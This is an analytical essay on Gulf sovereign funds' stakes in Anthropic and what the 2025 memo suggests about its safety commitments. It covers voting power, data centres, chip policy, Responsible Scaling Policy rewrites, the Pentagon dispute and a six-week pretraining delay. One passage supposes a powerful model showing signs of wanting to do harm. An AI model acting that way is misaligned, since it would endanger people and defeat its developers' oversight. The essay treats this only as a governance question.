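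G42, the Emirati company that co-founded MGX, had already faced this problem. In 2024 it agreed to buy $335 million of shares in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, and the CFIUS review delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The companies changed the deal to give G42 only non-voting shares, and in March 2025, four months before the memo, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared it.

CFIUS keeps its filings confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether it looked at the purchases by QIA and MGX or set any conditions.

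### What the Gulf funds can do with their shares

Anthropic's directors answer mainly to two bodies that the Gulf funds don't control. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of that general vote. They needed it because each founder has only a modest stake in the company, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes.

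The remaining 49.9% belongs to the holders of Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but almost no votes. Their holders, which include Amazon and Google, are "primarily strategic business partners".

Anthropic has not said which class of shares QIA and MGX own. But Varghese reports that MGX bought more shares in the November listing. Only Class A shares were sold in that listing, so MGX almost certainly has some votes. QIA probably does too, because it is a financial investor and not a business partner.

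Those votes give MGX and QIA very little power. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing, and Amazon and Google held 28% of them. If all the others were Class A, MGX's roughly 206 million shares would give it about 2% of that class and 1% of the general vote. On the higher estimate of its purchases, QIA would have a little over half as much. The founders could outvote both funds even if every other Class A shareholder joined them.

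QIA and MGX also have little influence over the trust. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule it if employees support them, but the two funds have no such power.

If "purely financial" means no votes at all, MGX's stake is not purely financial. Anthropic could have sold the Gulf funds non-voting shares, as it did with Amazon and Google. Their stakes were worth over $300 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Anthropic has been stricter with two American companies than with a fund whose chairman is a foreign government's security adviser. But the practical difference is small, because a 28% voting stake would matter far more than MGX's 1%.

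Under Delaware law, shareholders can also ask to inspect the company's books for a proper purpose. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, anyone with at least $2 million of its listed shares can sue to enforce its duty to balance profit against its public purpose. In theory, Qatar could bring such a suit.

Unusual rights are more likely to appear in private contracts. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google among them, but no separate contract with QIA or MGX. Either fund could still be a party to the investors' rights agreement, and a company doesn't have to publish a side letter that it considers too minor to matter to the public.

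No one has reported that a Gulf fund has terms like those in Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover chip rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% during a breach. Zinner cautions that such terms don't show that a supplier has pressured Anthropic, but they would let one do so.

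The evidence is weakest for the period before the listing. The founders' special share dates only from November 2026, more than a year after QIA first invested. Investors in private funding rounds usually get preferred shares, often with vetoes and information rights that end when a company lists. Anthropic has not disclosed what the two funds received while it was private, when it depended on them most.

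### How soft power works, and what a listing changes

A fund's soft power depends on the expected cost to Anthropic of refusing a request, such as one for early access to a new model. That cost is the chance that the fund then skips the next funding round, multiplied by the cost of replacing its money. Soft power therefore depends much more on how many other investors would buy Anthropic's shares than on how rich the fund is.

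By this measure, the Gulf funds had the most soft power at the start. A fund that offered $1 billion in August 2025 would have supplied at least a fifth of the round Anthropic then expected. QIA and MGX together supplied about 6% of the May 2026 round, on the higher estimate.

The Gulf funds were also named less prominently in May than in February. MGX co-led the February round, but the May announcement, which Singapore's state fund GIC (2026) also published, listed it among 18 "significant investors". QIA was not on that list, although Zawya reports that it took part in the round.

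By then, Gulf investors also depended on Anthropic to some extent. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying in several rounds had helped the firm keep an attractive average price. An investor that wants to buy again has reason not to make demands when investors want far more shares than the company is selling.

The listing made Anthropic less dependent again, because it can now sell shares to the whole market. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing, on top of the $131.7 billion it held in June. About $70.7 billion of its bills for computing and other contracts fall due in the year after September 2026. Together, the listing money and the June holdings would cover more than three years of bills that size, even without revenue from customers.

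But Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it may well need outside money again. Some of that could come as loans or as data centres that someone else pays for, and MGX invests heavily in data centres. A listed company can still have a large private creditor or landlord that it doesn't want to upset.

### Data centres and computing deals

Amodei's most concrete promise was to build no data centres in the Gulf, and Anthropic appears to have kept it. In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. Amazon also runs a very large site in Indiana for Anthropic. There is no known Anthropic data centre in the Gulf, and one would be hard to hide because it would need land, a lot of power and an American export licence for the chips.

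Anthropic has given up little by keeping the promise. Amazon and Google were eager to supply it in the United States, and after February 2026 the war with Iran made the Gulf a much less attractive place to build. DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026) describes strikes on technology and energy sites in the UAE and Bahrain, although the consultancy expected American-led investment there to recover in the long run. The war can't explain why Anthropic kept the promise during the seven months between the memo and the first strikes, when OpenAI was pressing ahead in Abu Dhabi.

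Cloud computing complicates the promise. Amazon resells Claude and has its own data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. If Amazon ran Claude there, Anthropic's model weights would be in the Gulf, which Anthropic warned against in March 2025, even though Anthropic had built nothing there itself. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

MGX and several partners also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company that leases out data center space, and committed another $5 billion to expand it, according to Varghese. No lease between Aligned and Anthropic is publicly known. Anthropic's cloud suppliers rent space from many owners, so Claude could run in an Aligned building without Anthropic signing anything with MGX. In that case MGX would collect some rent, but the machines would still be under American law.

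MGX has a much closer relationship with the French company Mistral. The two are planning up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with a French state bank, and Mistral will get priority access. Amodei said he wanted to avoid this sort of bundle of capital and hardware, although the hardware in this case would be in a democracy.

The State of AI, a website on the industry, reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, about $1.25 billion a month for computing until 2029. MGX, an investor in Anthropic, also owns shares in SpaceX. At a board meeting in October 2026, MGX's directors noted SpaceX's faster revenue growth from leasing computing capacity, and at $15 billion a year Anthropic must account for a good deal of it. The deal doesn't break any promise in the memo, since Musk controls SpaceX and MGX is only one of its shareholders, but it means that MGX profits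 from Anthropic through SpaceX as well as through its Anthropic shares.

### Chips and authoritarian states

Anthropic's public advocacy on China, where any caution caused by Gulf money would be likely to show, has if anything become harsher. In September 2025, days after it named QIA as an investor, Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. It argued that an authoritarian government can force companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services. The same argument would seem to apply to G42, but the rule covers only owners from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and it serves the UAE.

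In January 2026, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The following month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports export controls on chips, among other policies. It announced the gift in the same week as the funding round that MGX helped lead. The company's prospectus also discusses relations with China at length. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, highlights its warnings that new American rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers with Chinese links.

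Anthropic's criticism of China doesn't show that it is independent of its Gulf investors, because QIA and MGX lose nothing from it. They may even gain, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are easier for Abu Dhabi to buy. Anthropic's statements about the Gulf itself are a better test, and it has said much less on that subject.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. This was far below the yearly cap reported for the UAE in May 2025, but it gave companies close to two Gulf governments direct access to American chips. Anthropic does not seem to have objected in public.

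Amodei came closest to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. He listed undemocratic countries with large data centres among the actors who might misuse powerful AI, because their governments could seize the machines. He said he was less worried about them than about China, which develops its own frontier models. He did not name the UAE, or mention that its government and Qatar's had money in his company.

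That is milder than the memo, in which he had used Gulf data centres as an example of a serious danger. Soft power would explain the change, but so would Amodei's view, which he held long before 2025, that China is the greater threat, or a decision not to keep fighting over chips that Washington had already agreed to sell. By early 2026 the UAE and Qatar had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, so an American company that attacked their access to chips would have been attacking partners of its own government.

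These explanations would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic had disclosed its interest when it wrote about authoritarian governments in its May 2026 policy paper. That omission, which The Intercept criticised, therefore matters more than the size of MGX's stake.

### Saudi money

Anthropic is known to have enforced only one limit on Gulf shareholders, when it excluded Saudi buyers in 2024. No Saudi state investment in the company has become public since then.

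The listing has made the exclusion almost meaningless, because Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund can now buy Class A shares on the Nasdaq. Large investment managers must report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter, and the reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027. They may show whether the Saudi fund has bought any shares, and how many voting shares the Qatari and Abu Dhabi funds own.

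### How much to conclude from silence

Nobody has found any improper influence. This is a good reason to think there probably was none involving data centres, but it is weak evidence about soft power.

Suppose a reader initially sees a 30% chance that the Gulf funds have influenced Anthropic. If the influence took the form of a data centre, it would become public perhaps 95% of the time, so finding no evidence of it should lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If it took the form of a private request or a tactful silence, it might become public 20% of the time, so finding no evidence of it should lower the estimate only to about 26%.

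Even one in five may be too high. If an employee drops a paragraph about Abu Dhabi from a policy paper because it might annoy a shareholder, there is nothing for a journalist to find, and the employee may not be fully aware of the reason. Refusals are equally hard to see, so Amodei would get no credit for keeping his word.

| Promise in the memo | Result by December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
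| Take only narrowly scoped, purely financial investment | Kept in substance, as far as outsiders can tell | No known board seat, veto or special contract; MGX has about 1% of the general vote; terms before the listing undisclosed |
| Refuse other conditions | Not yet tested in public | No known request or refusal |
| Build no data centres in the region | Kept | Known sites are in the United States |
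| Enforce the acceptable use policy there | Not yet tested in public | G42 and MGX staff seem to have access to Claude; no known case of misuse |
| Remain less objectionable than competitors | Kept | OpenAI is building in Abu Dhabi; xAI announced a 500-megawatt Saudi data centre with HUMAIN |

Anthropic is best placed to settle the doubt about its use policy, because it already publishes reports on customers it has banned. In November 2025, for example, it accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude in a spying campaign. A similar report about an agency in the UAE or Qatar would be strong evidence that Anthropic's investors don't restrain the company. There may have been nothing to report, so the absence of such a report is only weak evidence of restraint by investors.

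### MGX's stakes in Anthropic's rivals

MGX does not need Anthropic to influence frontier AI. It had already added to its OpenAI stake four times when it helped lead the round in which OpenAI raised $122 billion, and it also joined a $20 billion round at xAI. If Abu Dhabi wants data centres, it can get them from OpenAI, which probably helps explain why Anthropic has not had to publicly resist a request for them.

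This weakens the case against Anthropic in one way. If Amodei had refused MGX's money, Abu Dhabi would still have had stakes in two other frontier developers, and Anthropic would have protected only itself. But Anthropic had been the only one of the three big independent American developers in which MGX was not known to hold shares. Once it accepted MGX's investment, none of the three could advise on the Gulf as a company without Gulf investors.

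As an investor in all three companies, MGX could also use what it learns about Anthropic's plans to decide how much to put into OpenAI, or to help G42, which has the same chairman. A private briefing would help it do this in a way that a 1% vote does not. Listed companies generally may not give material information to favoured shareholders without also publishing it, so Anthropic's listing has reduced this risk. Anthropic has not said what MGX could see before it listed.

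## What the episode says about Anthropic's safety commitments

The Gulf funds appear to have little say over Anthropic. The memo would matter much more if it showed how Anthropic will behave when its safety policy calls for it to stop or slow down while its rivals continue.

### Why the memo looks like a warning

Deciding whether to take Gulf money has a lot in common with deciding whether to pause work on a model. Amodei thought Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals if it refused the money, and it would also lose ground if it paused. Anthropic judged for itself whether the harm from the investment was acceptable, and it mostly judges for itself whether a model is safe enough. In both cases it can also tell itself that another company will go ahead anyway.

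A pessimist can go further and argue that if the company would not do without the few per cent of its funding that came from the Gulf, it is unlikely to give up a whole generation of models. Giving one up could mean losing customers, staff and its place at the frontier.

If the danger were clear, the reasons for stopping would also be far stronger, since a catastrophe is much worse than enriching a Gulf ruler. But the danger may not be clear. Amodei had no doubt that the Gulf's rulers were dictators, whereas a company with a worrying model may have only a few ambiguous test results.

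Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes in Anthropic's current safety policy, has said, speaking only for himself, that he would stop if a very powerful model showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm. If the evidence was unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond or just laugh at Anthropic and continue. Competitors' behaviour would therefore count most when the evidence was weakest, which is also when a company can most easily persuade itself to continue.

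### The policy then and now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Amodei wrote the memo. The company called it a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original 2023 policy as the first of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

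Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, seven months after the memo. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

The company explains the rewrite with the same collective-action argument that Amodei used about Gulf money. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to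 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

| | Memo on Gulf money | Current safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic wants from everyone | No race for Gulf favour | A strong argument, before going ahead, that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Expected result of acting alone | A "significant disadvantage" | Careless developers set the pace |
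| What Anthropic does instead | Seeks money without giving up control | Carries out its own safety plans and publishes reports on the risks |
| Limits that don't depend on rivals | No data centres in the Gulf, no conditions attached to money | Existing safeguards against weapons misuse, risk reports, outside review |
| Form | Leaked message to staff | Published policy that the board approves |

The policy compares poorly with the memo in two ways. Amodei wrote the memo after the race for Gulf money had begun, but Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause before that commitment had required a pause, and it concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Amodei's limit on Gulf data centres also applied whatever OpenAI did, while Anthropic's firmest promises to delay a dangerous model now depend on what its competitors do.

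Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. The term roughly means models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that contribute to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make a strong safety argument, it will wait until it can too.

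Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case people worry about most. The promise to use up a lead may also gain little time. The forum essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it needs one.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and its policy now says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This leaves Anthropic free to do the right thing, but an outsider would find it very hard to show that it had failed to consider a pause strongly enough. So asking whether Anthropic would obey its policy is less useful than it was in July 2025, since the company could keep going in the most dangerous kind of race and still comply.

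### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropic had never published a rule about investors, so Amodei could change course with a Slack message. Anthropic can't change its safety policy that way. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change, the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text with a list of the changes. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

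These rules make it difficult for Anthropic to break its policy secretly, but they do little to stop it from revising the policy openly. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In April, the trust gained the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. Other changes loosened it. Anthropic used to have to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but since July the minimum has been 200 employees.

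The harms of taking money from a questionable source also differ in kind from the harms of unsafe AI. When a hospital accepts a donation from a disreputable businessman, people don't conclude that its surgeons will stop washing their hands. People often have loose standards about money but strict ones about physical danger. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety rather than over its shareholders.

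A company that thinks it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer can present almost any delay as bad for safety. This weakens one possible defense of Anthropic, which is that Gulf money could at least pay for safety research, while releasing a dangerous model would defeat the company's purpose.

### How far one memo should move a fair judge

Suppose a reader in July 2025 thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was the kind of company that relaxes burdensome commitments under competition. In a group of 100 companies with those odds, 50 would be flexible and 50 strict. If a flexible company is 90% likely to produce something like the memo and a strict one is 50% likely to, 45 flexible companies and 25 strict ones would produce one. Of those 70 companies, 45 are flexible, so the reader should raise the estimate from 50% to about 64%.

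If only 30% of the firm companies would write such a memo, the total falls to 60 and the reader should move to 75%.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Critics and defenders would probably agree that a flexible company would take the money. They would disagree about how likely a firm company would be to take it. A defender would say that Anthropic had made no promise about investors, that Amodei sincerely thought the company needed the capital, and that a firm company might well have done the same. The defender might choose 70% instead of 50%, which gives a result of only 56%. A critic would choose 30% or less, arguing that a company willing to make real sacrifices for its principles would have tried other investors first.

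Readers might also start with different estimates. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" at every company. A reader who had started at 80% because of that pressure would have moved only to 88%, using the defender-friendly figure of 50%. The memo should matter most to people who had no firm opinion of Anthropic beforehand.

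Anyone who moved to 64% or 75% that summer was right to worry. The February 2026 rewrite was close to a direct example of the behavior hinted at in the memo, since Anthropic gave up a burdensome commitment and cited competition as the reason. The rewrite is much stronger evidence than the memo, so there is now little point in using the memo to guess whether Anthropic would ever do this. Three later decisions bear on how far it would go, which is still an open question.

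### The Pentagon

Days after the rewrite, Anthropic held to a different commitment. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* recounts.

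The direct cost was a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what customers paid Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The label threatened to cost much more, because companies that work for the Pentagon might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic still listed the dispute among its risks for investors in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the refusal won the company a lot of public sympathy, and three months later investors valued it at $965 billion.

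This refusal is the best evidence against a gloomy reading of the memo. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, so Anthropic could have told itself that the military would get AI anyway, and it still refused. Suppose a flexible company had a 30% chance of holding out like this and a firm one 60%. A reader who thought after the memo that Anthropic was 64% likely to be flexible would drop to 47%, and a reader at 75% would drop to 60%, which would undo most of the memo's effect.

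Those figures may be too favorable to Anthropic, however. The pressure came from a customer, and keeping the two limits did not slow the company's research, whereas a pause would.

### The prospectus

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A month later, Anthropic had to explain its plans to potential shareholders.

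Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

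Anthropic gave up nothing by making these statements, which suggest it would keep going. They deserve some weight, because a company that seriously expected to stop alone would have reason to warn its investors. Still, lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, and Mowshowitz thinks this one understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

The listing may make a pause harder. SAN suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was too slow and too safe, and its executives would have to answer them every quarter. The founders' special share protects them from being voted out, but a falling share price would still hurt the staff, who own a lot of stock.

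### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model.) He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic plans to use the time to improve alignment, which means getting models to act as people intend, and to protect the model weights from theft.

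Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

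*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training begins.

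The same forecasters thought more of another promise in the essay, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. They estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of very fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has so far offered it only as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, harshly criticized the promise. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says it would slow the car to 85 km/h.

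Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third said that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, the pause put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company may be able to check some of this, but no public evidence settles these questions yet.

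The delay is mild evidence of restraint. Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals, although on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus it was not supposed to. But it chose a delay of a length it could manage, just after the largest share sale on record. An open-ended pause while a competitor pulled ahead would be a very different test of its commitments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is firmer than his July 2025 podcast interview, in which he did not say that Anthropic would stop alone. The condition is also very hard to meet, because Amodei could believe that one particular model was too dangerous to release and still believe that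 somebody could eventually build AI safely.

### Critics who see a pattern

Many of Anthropic's critics see the memo as one of many complaints about the company. Some say that in Anthropic's early years, Amodei gave at least two investors the impression that it would not release models more capable than its competitors' best. It has routinely released such models since 2024. According to one critic, employees replied that holding them back had been a general intention and never an explicit commitment.

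As with the supposed rule about Gulf money, a fair reader can conclude that Anthropic did not break its word and still learn to trust only what it has put in writing.

The safety policy is harder to defend this way, because Anthropic did put it in writing. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its stricter "ASL-3" security standard to a model, the company narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that such employees were few and did not much affect the risks in question, which may be right, but the timing looked bad. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if proceeding would be dangerous.

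An Anthropic employee answered this sort of complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the employee admitted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

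This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who was relying on the policy. If a company may drop a commitment whenever its rivals fail to match it, the commitment doesn't protect against a race, which was the main thing people wanted it to do.

In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He objected to several things, including the rewritten safety policy, $500 billion of computing deals and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. He also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker document to satisfy legal requirements, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Anthropic confirms in its safety policy that it addresses laws such as California's in separate documents, so the policy itself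 may have less legal force than a reader would expect.

In a long reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, called several of the items ordinary business, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He then gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list included holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Amodei also cited the Pentagon dispute, strong safeguards against biological weapons, and support for California's AI safety law.

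Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Calvin and Amodei are also partly addressing different questions. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, sometimes a great deal of it. Calvin is more worried about whether it will give up its position in the race. Holding back Mythos is the only item here that comes close to that, though Anthropic had already trained the model.

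So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, makes a different demand of AI company leaders, who say that they can't stop AI development and can only do it more safely than their competitors. So8res is unsure whether this argument can justify building superintelligence, but argues that anyone who relies on it must do everything possible to change the circumstances. Amodei partly did this in his November essay, where he proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous training runs, including Anthropic's, but he made no similar proposal about foreign ownership after the memo.

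Employees may be the most important check on Anthropic. One who joined in 2021 told critics online about a written list of personal limits, and promised to resign if Anthropic crossed them. The list included a severe or wilful violation of the safety policy. Another commenter asked what would count as a violation if the 2026 rewrite did not, which is hard to answer because a company that can openly change its policy rarely needs to violate it.

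Two events planned for January 2027 should add to the evidence. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the 15th, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed pretraining is also due to begin that month. If the security and alignment work is unfinished by then and Anthropic waits longer while its competitors keep training, that decision would be unexpected given both the memo and its current policy.
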